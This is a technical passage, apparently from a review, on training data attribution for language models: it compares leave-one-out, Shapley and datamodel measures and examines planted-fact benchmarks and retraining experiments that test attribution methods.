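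A fact with a handful of interchangeable sources is harder for a linear model to handle than a visual category learned from thousands of photographs, each of which probably adds a little. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of redundancy with small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to follow chains of additions, such as +4, then +7, then +3. The training data had 24 optional groups of examples. In each chain, two steps depended on which groups were included, and three interchangeable groups taught each of those steps. After 1,024 training subsets, a linear datamodel left 67% of the variance in new outcomes unexplained, while a datamodel that allowed for interactions among many groups left 7%.

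The three paraphrases show why one needs such interactions. The exact formula for recall is

$$v = 0.05 + 0.85\,\big[1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]$$

When multiplied out, the formula contains a term for every pair of paraphrases and one for all three together. With ten paraphrases, it would contain over a thousand terms. Heidari and colleagues avoid listing the terms by storing the function as a small number of products like the one in the formula. An experimenter who planted the paraphrases knows which documents state the fact, and can therefore use a simpler regression on the number of those documents present. With a separate estimate for each number, it will fit the example exactly.

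### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Suppose someone adds the three paraphrases to the training data one at a time, in random order, retraining after each. Whichever comes first raises recall by 0.85, and the others add nothing. Each paraphrase comes first a third of the time, so its average gain, which is its Shapley value, is 0.85 / 3 ≈ 0.283.

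In general, for $n$ documents and a function $v(S)$ that gives recall after training on subset $S$, the value of document $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction in the Shapley formula is the probability that exactly the documents in $S$ come before document $i$ in a random order. The values always sum to the joint effect, here 0.85. Interchangeable documents get equal values, and a document that never changes the result gets zero. *Data Shapley* (2019) applied Shapley values to training data and argued that leave-one-out doesn't value data equitably.

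The Shapley value can seldom be calculated exactly. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) developed approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* because exact calculation often takes exponential time. The Shapley value also gives equal weight to every size of subset, so if credit is divided among all the documents in a language model's training corpus, much of the calculation depends on models trained on too little text to answer any question. One can avoid this by keeping the ordinary corpus in every training run and dividing credit only among the planted documents.

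Each source's credit also depends on what counts as one source. Suppose two of the paraphrases are on the same website. The website gets 2 × 0.283 = 0.567 if they count as separate documents. If the website counts as one source, there are two sources, and each gets 0.425. Neither division is wrong, but anyone who wants to pay websites for their data would have to choose one.

Heidari and colleagues give a neat way to see how the different measures are related. Let $g(t)$ be the average amount that one document adds when each of the others is present with probability $t$. In the example, a paraphrase adds 0.85 if both others are missing and nothing otherwise, so

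$$g(t) = 0.85\,(1-t)^2$$

The leave-one-out value is $g(1) = 0$. The datamodel coefficient for half-size subsets, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, is $g(0.5) = 0.2125$. The Shapley value is the average of $g(t)$ over all $t$ from 0 to 1, which is 0.283.

| Measure | Each paraphrase | Sum of three | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | How far would recall fall if only this document were missing? |
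| Datamodel coefficient | 0.2125 | 0.6375 | How much does this document add, on average, in random half-size subsets? |
| Shapley value | 0.283 | 0.85 | What is this document's share of the joint effect? |
| Joint removal | – | 0.85 | How far would recall fall if all three were missing? |

Someone deciding whether to delete one document from a corpus needs the leave-one-out figure, while making the model forget Oskild's birthplace requires knowing the effect of joint removal. The Shapley value is the natural choice for dividing credit, but it's wrong for both of these purposes because it doesn't predict the result of any single retraining run.

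The measures disagree this much only because the redundancy is complete. Suppose instead that recall rises gradually, from 0.05 with no paraphrases to 0.40 with one, 0.70 with two and 0.90 with three. Then the leave-one-out effect is 0.20, the datamodel coefficient is 0.2875 and the Shapley value is 0.283.

### The linear datamodeling score

If an attribution method has estimated the influence of every document, those estimates should predict how models trained on new subsets behave. Park and colleagues made this into a test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and train a model on each. For each subset, they also add up the scores $\tau_i$ that the attribution method gave to the documents in it. The LDS for a query is the rank correlation between the sums and the real outputs:

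$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big(y_1, \dots, y_m\big),\ \Big(\sum_{i \in S_1}\tau_i,\ \dots,\ \sum_{i \in S_m}\tau_i\Big)\Big)$$

The score for the method is the average over queries. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate it.

For example, suppose there are five subsets, and the sums are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6. Models trained on these subsets give the right answer with log-odds of −1.9, −0.4, −0.8, 1.2 and 2.0. The two rankings agree except that the second and third subsets have changed places. Each of these is off by one rank, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and

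$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.9$$

LDS depends only on rankings, so a method whose scores were all ten times too large would get the same LDS. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method gets the size of an effect right.

The LDS is also higher when a method divides credit equally. Suppose the subsets are the eight possible combinations of the three paraphrases, each used once. A method that gives the paraphrases equal positive scores gets an LDS of 0.61, and one that credits a single paraphrase and ignores the other two gets 0.38. Even the equal division falls well short of 1, because adding scores can't reproduce a recall that jumps with the first paraphrase and then stays level. A method that reports the leave-one-out effects exactly gives all three paraphrases a score of 0. It fails the test because its sums are the same for every subset and can't correlate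 with recall.

Random variation between training runs lowers the score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that averaging the outputs over $R$ seeds per subset reduces the correlation by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

compared with what one would find using infinitely many seeds. In this formula $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly in their experiments.) For image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the median $\lambda$ was 3.43, so a method with a true score of 0.50 would appear to score about 0.24 with one seed per subset and 0.39 with five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the median was only 0.39, and the same method would appear to score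 0.42 with one seed. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that most seed noise comes from the initial weights, since all the GPT-2 runs started from the same pretrained ones.

More subsets don't help with this noise, but Vary and colleagues correct for it by estimating it from the variation between seeds and subtracting it. Two seeds per subset are enough for this. They also correct a smaller bias that comes from using few subsets, which averaging over queries can't remove. On CIFAR-10, using 32 subsets with this second correction was as accurate as using 96 without it.

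### Which subsets and which output?

The fraction of the data in each subset has a large effect on what a datamodel can detect. If any one copy is enough to teach a fact, the coefficient of each of $n$ copies is $0.85\,(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction. For three and ten copies, that gives:

| Fraction of data in each subset | Coefficient, 3 copies | Subsets with none of the 3 | Coefficient, 10 copies | Subsets with none of the 10 |
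|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.689 | 73% | 0.329 | 35% |
| 50% | 0.2125 | 12.5% | 0.0017 | 0.1% |
| 75% | 0.053 | 1.6% | 0.000003 | about 1 in a million |

With half-size subsets, the coefficient for one of ten copies would be too small to distinguish from noise. Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. For one test photograph, datamodels based on 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that datamodels based on 50% subsets missed. In other cases, datamodels based on the larger subsets identified similar images that those based on the smaller subsets missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets reveal the influence of larger groups. They fitted datamodels at several subset fractions because each predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others.

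A language model trained on a small subset, such as a tenth of the corpus, is worse than one trained on all of it, and it may need more copies to learn a fact that the full model could learn from one. The results would then be accurate only for the weaker model. Planted documents avoid this problem because the experimenter can keep the ordinary corpus in every run and vary only the planted part. With ten paraphrases of a fact, the experimenter could pick a number from 0 to 10 at random for each run and plant that many. On average, one run in eleven would contain none of them.

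Ilyas and colleagues advise against recording only whether the model's output was right, because that discards information about the model's confidence and because least-squares regression isn't designed for an outcome that is either 0 or 1. They used the logit of the right class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For language models, the closest equivalent to this margin is the log-odds of the right answer.

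Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. A sum of coefficients can exceed 1, as it did for the three paraphrases, but any log-odds value corresponds to a valid probability. Treated as probabilities and converted to log-odds, the example's recall figures of 0.90 and 0.05 become 2.20 and −2.94. A line fitted to these values predicts a probability of 0.97 with all three paraphrases. With none, it still predicts 0.41 instead of 0.05, so log-odds don't solve the problem of redundancy.

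The choice between probabilities and log-odds matters less for the LDS than for the regression. Converting probabilities to log-odds doesn't change their order, so with one run per subset the rank correlation is the same. It can differ only when results are averaged over several seeds, because averaging log-odds can rank the subsets differently from averaging probabilities.

### How a good average can hide a failure

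Suppose ten documents state Oskild's birthplace and an experimenter computes the LDS with the usual 100 half-size subsets. There is about a 9% chance that at least one subset lacks all ten documents. In the other 91% of cases, every model is trained on at least one of them and reproduces the fact equally well. Any differences in output then come from the seed and from small effects of other text. An attribution method that predicted those small effects well could get a high LDS on this query while scoring all ten documents zero.

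With three documents, 12 or 13 of the 100 subsets would lack all of them, so a method that missed them would score noticeably lower on the query. But few people would look at the score for one query. One of Vary and colleagues' experiments had 481 queries and an average LDS of 0.464, so a fall from 0.464 to zero on a single query would lower the average by about 0.001. Readers can therefore learn little from published averages about how well a method traces rare facts, which are the ones people most often want to trace.

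Detecting such failures requires removing all the sources at once. Heidari and colleagues did this in the experiment with chains of additions, where they used each datamodel to predict how much the log-probability of the right answer would change if all three groups that taught one step were missing. The linear datamodel's typical error was 2.74 nats, and their best model's was 1.40, which is still large. The linear datamodel was also poor at predicting the effect of removing a single group, with an error of 1.18 nats, compared with 0.56 for a baseline that used only the number of groups present. This fits the example of the three paraphrases, where the linear datamodel predicts a loss from removing one document even though the others make up for it.

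### Results for language models

Researchers have computed the LDS for language models mostly by fine-tuning small models on general text. In the largest of these experiments, which used 481 queries, Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 400 random halves of WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, with 20 seeds for each half, or 8,000 runs in all. Each query was a whole passage that the model had not trained on, and they measured how well the model predicted it. EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions, scored 0.464 when averaged over ten trained models and tested with five seeds per subset. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, reports a similar test with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 and 50 queries. In that test, the LDS values for EK-FAC and two other gradient-based methods were similar to those published earlier.

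*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a much lower LDS for its method, 0.11 at best, even after a wide search for good settings. That test used 100 half-size subsets and Pythia-14M, a model about a ninth the size of GPT-2. The fourfold gap between this score and EK-FAC's doesn't show how much better EK-FAC is, because the models, the training and the number of subsets all differ. Subset counts of about 100 are common, and *LoRIF* (2026) also uses 100 random halves.

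*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) comes closer to pretraining. Its LDS test uses a language model trained on WikiText-103 (232,585 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 119 million tokens). This is still tiny by pretraining standards, and the test concerns the model's output in general, not its recall of facts.

Another of Heidari and colleagues' experiments comes closest to a datamodel of facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, 96 times on documents that taught five associations between a sport and a kind of music. Each association had two optional groups of four documents, one group for the sport and one for the music, and every run also included 80 background documents. The 96 runs covered 88 different subsets of these ten groups. On held-out subsets, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the log-probability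 of the answers, and a single datamodel with many-way interactions explained 67%. The improvement is modest, given that results varied by 5 to 8 percentage points depending on which subsets were used for fitting, and adding only pairwise interactions didn't help. So a linear datamodel may be a fair approximation when the groups of documents don't simply repeat each other.

There seems to be no published datamodel of facts that a language model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, which is some of what one would need, but they considered a regression like Ilyas and colleagues' computationally infeasible for language models. This is less of an obstacle for planted facts, because a regression over ten planted paraphrases needs only ten coefficients, or just one estimate for each number of paraphrases present, while one over Zhang and colleagues' corpus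 would need a coefficient for each of 2.1 million documents.

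## Is retraining still needed when the fact was planted?

An experimenter who plants a fact already knows which documents state it. For several benchmarks, researchers therefore train a model once, with the planted documents, and grade attribution methods only by whether they find those documents. If that is good enough, nobody has to train a second model without the documents, and experiments with planted facts take far less compute.

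### The argument from construction

Akyürek and colleagues argued in 2022, under the name "novel fact injection", that if a model can produce a fact only after fine-tuning on examples that state it, it must have learned the fact from those examples. With real facts, we can't be sure where the model learned the answer, because it may have partly known it already or inferred it from other text.

FTRACE-Synth removes these doubts by using invented, unrelated facts. It has 5,000 entities with numbers for names, linked at random by 37 relations taken from T-REx. For example, the correct answer to where entity 3300 "was written" is entity 997. mT5-base answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

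The removal effect also depends on recall without the documents, which one can calculate for FTRACE-Synth without training a model. A model trained on all the facts except the one being tested could only guess among 5,000 entities, so it would be right about 0.02% of the time. The documents' joint effect is therefore about 81 percentage points, and retraining without them would only confirm this.

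This argument seems right about the combined effect of all the documents that state a fact. It doesn't establish the effect of any one of them, or whether other documents helped. It gives the size of the combined effect only if we can predict how the model would score without those documents.

### How wording affects the search

Labels known by construction do make it possible to grade a search. On FTRACE-Synth, the best version of TracIn ranked a labelled document first for every query, while BM25 had an MRR of 0.88. Across queries, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten documents were labelled sources, against 52% of BM25's. TracIn sorted only a small candidate set, so its scores are upper limits on its performance in the full collection. BM25's scores are exact, because the set includes its top results. BM25 had done better than TracIn on real facts. The order changed at least partly because Akyürek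 and colleagues gave each entity four names, two with Arabic numerals and two with Roman ones. BM25 can't match a query about "entity-4" to a document about "IV-entity" by name.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) set a harder search in more natural text. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles that three language models wrote about people, places and events that don't exist. They continued the pretraining of nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and on rewritten versions of them. Then they asked five questions per article, none of which had appeared in training.

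Some of the rewritten versions keep the facts and count as sources. Others, which Li and colleagues call anti-documents, keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions, so they never count as sources. A method based only on text similarity will tend to rank anti-documents highly.

For each question, Li and colleagues checked whether at least one source was among the top ten documents. With plainly worded questions, the best of eleven text-search methods succeeded 55.7% of the time, averaged over the nine models. When they rewrote the questions to be indirect, it succeeded 12.0% of the time. A ranker trained on the construction labels of 80% of the articles and tested on the rest reached 77.2% on the plain questions and 17.7% on the indirect ones.

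That is an improvement for an auditor who wants a short list of documents to read. But the ranker was trained on labels that record which documents support an answer, so its success is evidence that it can find supporting documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing a high rank as evidence of support, not as a definitive claim about what caused the answer.

In a third benchmark, BM25 found nearly everything. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built CATT to vary one feature of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on two kinds of invented facts:

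- **Functions.** Each invented function returns the same invented symbol whatever the input. The documents explain this in seven styles, such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a set of software tests. The queries ask for the output in a phrase that none of the documents contains.
- **Rules.** Each rule sends a category of objects, such as luggage, to a queue called Cedar or one called Birch, depending on one of four properties. A bag might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

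Yu and colleagues score a method by Recall@N, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that the method ranks in its top $N$. This measures the search, not the model's recall of the fact. BM25 scored 1.00 on both tasks because the function's name or the words for the properties appear in both the query and the correct documents. So one can find all the correct documents from the text alone, whether or not the model learned anything.

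### What would the model answer without the documents?

In the same benchmarks, it is only sometimes obvious whether a model would recall the fact without the planted documents. *DATE-LM*, which plants false answers to factual questions, is included for comparison.

| Planted facts | Recall with the documents | Recall without them | Basis for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE-Synth | 81% | about 0.02% | 5,000 possible answers |
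| CATT functions (5 or more documents per fact) | 100% | about 0% | the answer appears only in the fact's own documents |
| CATT rules (3 to 50 documents per fact) | 69–96% | about 50% | two possible answers |
| *DATE-LM* false answers | 9–44% | 1–2% | measured |

Yu and colleagues say that any correct answer in either of their tasks comes only from the planted documents. This is very nearly true for the functions, but it can't be true for the rules, because the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B gets 50.0% right by almost always choosing the queue that the question names first.

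With three documents per rule, accuracy was 68.6%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with even odds, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.686, \qquad k = 0.372$$

So the documents taught about 37% of the answers, and about 31% were lucky guesses. A separate test by Yu and colleagues gives nearly the same figure. They change one property of the object at a time, measure how often the answer changes when it should, and subtract how often it changes when it shouldn't. The difference was 39% with three documents per rule and 90% with 50, where the guessing formula gives 92%.

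This supports the argument from construction, since well-chosen queries can separate learning from guessing without a second training run. But guesses aren't always random. In 32 of CATT's 50 main categories, objects that lack the deciding property go to Cedar. A model could learn that tendency from the other rules and do slightly better than 50% on a rule it had never read. The size of that advantage is hard to calculate, but training without the rule would measure it directly.

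FakeWiki may have a similar problem because language models wrote its articles, and a detail that one model is likely to invent may be easy for another to predict. If Maren Oskild were a character in one of these articles, her birthplace might well be the sort of town that any model would generate for a composer with that name.

When the fact was planted, experimenters still need to train with several seeds. They know in advance what a model would score without the planted documents, but the score with them varies between training runs. With ten documents per rule, accuracy averaged 87.6%, with a standard deviation of 13 points across three models that differed only in the order of their training data.

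### Fifty documents for one fact

Planting a fact gives every document that states it the same label. If only one document states the fact, the label identifies the document that taught it. CATT shows what happens as the number of such documents grows.

TRAK's Recall@N was 0.88 with one document per function but fell to 0.07 with 50, close to the 0.02 expected from a random ranking. EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues treat this as a failure of the methods, and some of it surely is. TRAK compresses each gradient to save memory, and a version with much less compression scored 0.97 with one document and 0.51 with 50.

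But a low score for each of 50 documents could also be correct. The model already reached 100% accuracy on the functions with five documents per fact, so removing one of 50 would probably change nothing, for the same reason that removing any one of Oskild's three paraphrases had no effect in leave-one-out retraining. A method that estimated these individual effects perfectly would score every document close to zero and rank them mostly by noise, so it would also fail when judged against the construction labels.

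(The number of documents isn't the only thing that changed. Yu and colleagues kept the length of training at about 1,000 steps, so the model read each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50.)

They found two changes that restore most of the lost score. Gradient-based methods usually measure a document's prediction error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to each token. Yu and colleagues replaced this with the negative log-odds. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

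$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Suppose a fine-tuned model predicts the function's answer with a probability of 0.99 and some unimportant word with a probability of 0.5. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient for the answer by 0.01 and the gradient for the other word by 0.5, so the token that states the fact contributes very little because the model has learned it well. Using log-odds instead removes this scaling. The second change is to score a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of its roughly 240 tokens.

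The two changes work much better together. For Grad-Dot, which multiplies the gradients of the query and the document, Recall@N in one difficult setting was 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all of CATT, the combination added 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods that Yu and colleagues could compare in this way. On the rules, even the best gradient-based method, EK-FAC, rose only from 0.19 to 0.55, still far below BM25.

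The improved methods are better at finding documents that state the answer, but they may not be better at finding the documents that caused it. Influence functions approximate the effect of removing a document because they use the gradient of the loss the model was trained on. That derivation no longer applies when a different loss is used for the documents, so retraining is needed to find out whether the new scores predict the effect of removal. Yu and colleagues did retrain with the changed loss and got encouraging results, but they tested natural facts rather than CATT's planted ones.

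### Documents that never state the fact

The opposite problem is a document that affects the answer without being labelled as a source. In one version of the function task, Yu and colleagues added a one-line distractor for every real document. Each distractor uses the exact wording of the query and ends in the right answer, but it's about a different function, so by construction it isn't a source.

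With distractors in the training data, TRAK's Recall@N was 0.01 or less regardless of the number of documents, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. Part of the cause is that the scoring averages over tokens, which favours short documents, and a distractor has about 12 tokens. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, Grad-Dot's result improved from 0.05 to 0.85.

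A high score for a distractor may not be a mistake, because the distractor trains the model to complete this exact phrase with this exact symbol. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, documents containing none of the tested facts raised recall by teaching the form of the query, and distractors might help in the same way.

CATT contains some evidence on this, because Yu and colleagues trained models on the same function documents with and without distractors. They report the accuracy of both to confirm that the models learned the facts, but the figures also show what the distractors did:

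| Documents per function | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 100% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 100% | 90.1% |

Accuracy was lower with distractors in every row, by about 10 points on average. So the distractors don't seem to have helped as a group, and the methods that ranked them above the real documents were probably wrong. The comparison is rough, because the models with distractors trained for twice as many steps, and with ten documents per function the standard deviation across seeds was 25 points. But only a comparison between training runs could have shown even this much, because a document labeled as not stating the fact could still raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged.

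FakeWiki's anti-documents raise the same question, since the models seem to have trained on them as well. Suppose an anti-document changes Oskild's birthplace from Tarvik to Ostrel, and the model answers "Ostrel". The anti-document caused that answer, but the labelling rule never counts an anti-document as a source. An anti-document that only leaves out the birthplace might still help the model learn who Oskild was. Retraining without the anti-documents would show whether either effect is common.

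### Retraining on planted falsehoods

*DATE-LM* also tests its construction labels by retraining. It replaces the true answer with a false one in half of each entity's examples. One altered example says that Caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada.

The test queries come from examples held out of training. One asks where Pietro Ferrero died, and the fine-tuned model says Canada instead of Italy. Apparently no training document says that Ferrero died in Canada. The model has extended a pattern from other questions whose true answer is Italy. The labels still count all the altered examples for that entity as sources of the answer.

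Here the argument from construction doesn't even establish joint responsibility, so it's necessary to compare models trained with and without the planted data. Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted false answer to 43.6% of the held-out questions with the data and 1.9% without it. For Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 13.6% and 0.8%, and for Pythia-1B they were 9.1% and 2.3%. The models clearly learned the falsehoods from the altered examples, but some learned them much better than others.

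For the retraining test, *DATE-LM* keeps only the queries on which the model gave the false answer five times out of five. Each attribution method ranks the training examples, and the ten highest-ranked ones for each entity are left out of a new training run. The lower the share of false answers that survive, the better the method has done. Besides BM25 and Grad-Dot, the methods include:

- Rep-Sim, which compares the model's internal representations of the two texts;
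- Grad-Sim, which compares the directions of their gradients and ignores their size;
- LESS, a similar method designed for selecting fine-tuning data;
- DataInf, which approximates influence functions, as EK-FAC does.

In the table, "found" is the share of labelled sources that rank among the top 50 examples (Recall@50), and "survived" is the share of false answers that remain after retraining.

| Method | Pythia-1B: found | survived | Llama-3.2-1B: found | survived | Llama-3.1-8B: found | survived |
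|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 17.9% | 23.6% | 22.2% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Rep-Sim | 37.6% | 13.3% | 55.2% | 28.3% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Grad-Dot | 46.6% | 17.0% | 46.5% | 24.1% | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Grad-Sim | 49.3% | 12.7% | 58.4% | 10.2% | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 50.0% | 12.4% | 57.3% | 14.8% | 49.1% | 23.0% |
| DataInf | 47.2% | 15.5% | 47.5% | 19.4% | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 15.5% | 48.5% | 14.8% | – | – |

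The same method ranks first on both measures for every model. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.72 for Pythia-1B, 0.58 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B, though these figures are imprecise because they compare only five to seven methods. The labels known by construction are therefore a fair guide to which method will do well in retraining.

A method's search score on planted documents is a poor guide to how well it will do in retraining. On Llama-3.1-8B, Rep-Sim and Grad-Sim found almost exactly the same share of the labelled sources, but when the model was retrained without the examples each method picked, 20.2% of the false answers remained for Rep-Sim and 1.0% for Grad-Sim. On Llama-3.2-1B, Rep-Sim found more than twice as many sources as BM25 but came last in retraining. The two measures can disagree because retraining removes only ten examples per entity while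 the search score covers 50, and because some labelled examples may matter much more than others.

*DATE-LM* concludes that attribution methods beat the simpler baselines. That holds for Grad-Sim on all three models, but Grad-Dot did worse than BM25 on both Llama models and also worse than Rep-Sim on the larger one.

The small differences in the table mean little. The five runs that *DATE-LM* averages over are rounds of questions put to a retrained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The number of queries is also small. The sizes given for the dataset imply about 275 held-out questions, so at most about 25 can have qualified for Pythia-1B. The gap between LESS and Grad-Sim on that model amounts to less than one question. The 19-point gap between Rep-Sim and Grad-Sim on Llama-3.1-8B could amount to more than 20 questions and is much harder to dismiss, but it would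 still be worth checking with other seeds.

The test also has no control run, so the overall fall in false answers is hard to interpret. Each entity had about 62 altered examples on average, so removing ten left most of them in place, yet at least two thirds of the false answers disappeared in every case. True and false examples may have been so evenly matched that removing a few false ones was enough to change the model's answers. Alternatively, many of the false answers may have been likely to disappear in any new training run. Retraining with nothing removed, and again with ten random altered examples removed per entity, would distinguish between the two explanations.

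### When is one run enough?

The answer depends on the claim. For the fact that Maren Oskild was born in Tarvik, the main possibilities are:

| Claim | Does construction support it? | Training run needed |
|---|---|---|
| The planted documents together taught the model this fact | Yes, if it couldn't guess or infer the answer | None beyond the first |
| They raised recall by 58 points | Only if recall without them is predictable | One without any of them |
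| One paraphrase contributed more than another | No | Several, on random subsets of the paraphrases |
| Documents about other composers helped | No | One with this fact planted alone |
| An attribution method finds the documents that matter | No, only that it finds those stating the fact | One without its top-ranked documents, and a control run |

Each extra run needs repeating with several seeds. The run without any of the fact's documents takes the least compute per fact, because a crossover provides it for every planted fact at once. Measuring the contribution of individual paraphrases takes the most compute, and most experimenters could reasonably skip it unless someone's payment or liability depends on the answer.

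## What happens when the documents labelled as sources are removed?

FTRACE-TREx uses co-mention labels to identify a fact's sources. If a model learned the fact from the labelled sentences, retraining without them should remove it. Two studies ran this test three years apart, and in both the retrained model kept most of the facts.

### The 2023 experiment

Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on the benchmark's 1.56 million examples and collected the queries that it answered correctly only after fine-tuning. In one test, they then compared three methods by how well they found the labelled proponents. BM25 did best by far, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn.

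They also drew 50 of the newly learned facts and made three smaller training sets. The first excluded the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, the second excluded the 500 that BM25 ranked highest for each, and the third excluded every labelled proponent of the 50 facts. They fine-tuned the original model again on each set and averaged the results over eight models.

| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
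|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled proponents | 10,780 | 12% |

Removing all the proponents, the sentences that supposedly taught the facts, did about a third as much damage as removing the set TRAK selected. TRAK's set was 66% larger, which makes the comparison a little unfair. But BM25's set was larger still and did the least damage, so size can't be the main reason for the difference. All three sets were small, at most 1.2% of the training data.

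Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's low search score reflects a flaw in the benchmark, because TRAK finds the examples that influence the model even though they aren't the ones labelled as sources.

### Why the starting point isn't 100%

The falls in the 2023 table start from 100% because Park and colleagues chose the 50 facts from those the first fine-tuned model answered correctly. A new model trained on exactly the same data would probably get some of them wrong.

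Suppose a model has a 70% chance, over random seeds, of learning each fact in some group. The experimenter trains one model and keeps only the facts it got right, so this model scores 100% on the sample. The next model, trained on the same data with a different seed, will score about 70%, a drop of 30 points even though no documents were removed.

Yu and colleagues measured the size of this effect when they repeated the experiment in 2026. They trained eight control models without removing any documents and tested them on 50 facts that an earlier model had answered correctly. The controls scored between 80% and 92%, averaging 86%. Measured from 100%, removing nothing would therefore have appeared to cause a loss of 14 points, more than the 2023 figures for removing BM25's choices (10) or the labelled proponents (12).

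We can't subtract 14 points from the 2023 results, because the facts and the training differed, but those results do limit how large the chance loss can have been. The models retrained without BM25's choices still scored 90%. Unless removing those examples improved recall, control runs in 2023 would have scored at least 90%, so chance accounts for at most about 10 points of each loss. Removing TRAK's choices therefore had a real effect of 24 to 34 points, and removing the labelled proponents had one of 2 to 12. These ranges ignore sampling error. The correction takes the same amount off every result, so the order of the methods stays the same. But it changes the conclusion about the labelled proponents, whose removal may have had almost no effect.

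### The same number of examples for every method

Yu and colleagues also used mT5-small and trained it for 60,000 steps, which raised the share of queries it answered correctly from 10.7% to 33.7%. This gave them 8,437 newly learned facts. They drew 50 at random from those the model already answered correctly at step 30,000, to avoid facts it happened to get right only at the end.

The 50 facts have 11,522 labelled proponents in total, or about 230 each, compared with an average of 83 across the whole benchmark. The sample therefore seems to lean towards facts that appear often in the training data, as would be expected if models learn such facts more easily.

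Pooling each fact's top 500 examples, as in 2023, gives sets of very different sizes, because some methods pick the same examples for many facts. In the 2026 runs, the sets would have ranged from 4,800 to 18,200 examples. To make them equal, Yu and colleagues went through the 50 facts in turn, removing the next-ranked example for each and skipping any already gone, until they reached a fixed total. They used totals of 2,000, 5,000 and 11,522, the last matching the number of labelled proponents.

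They tested TRAK, EK-FAC and Grad-Dot, each as published and with the changed loss, which uses negative log-odds instead of cross-entropy. For EK-FAC and Grad-Dot, they also tried scoring each example by its ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows how far accuracy fell compared with the control runs, in percentage points, with one standard error. The last two columns are for the largest removal. "Related facts" are the 5,797 other newly learned facts that share a relation, such as place of birth, with one of the 50.

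| Examples removed | 2,000 | 5,000 | 11,522 | Share of proponents removed | Fall on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 9 ± 3 | 10 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 ± 3 | 28 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, as published, top 10 tokens | 14 ± 2 | 19 ± 3 | 34 ± 2 | 17% | 11.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 ± 2 | 28 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 27% | 15.3 |
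| EK-FAC, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 20 ± 3 | 32 ± 3 | 46 ± 3 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Grad-Dot, as published | 3 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 7 ± 3 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot, as published, top 10 tokens | 4 ± 1 | 6 ± 2 | 12 ± 4 | 10% | 5.5 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds | 8 ± 2 | 22 ± 2 | 22 ± 3 | 17% | 8.4 |
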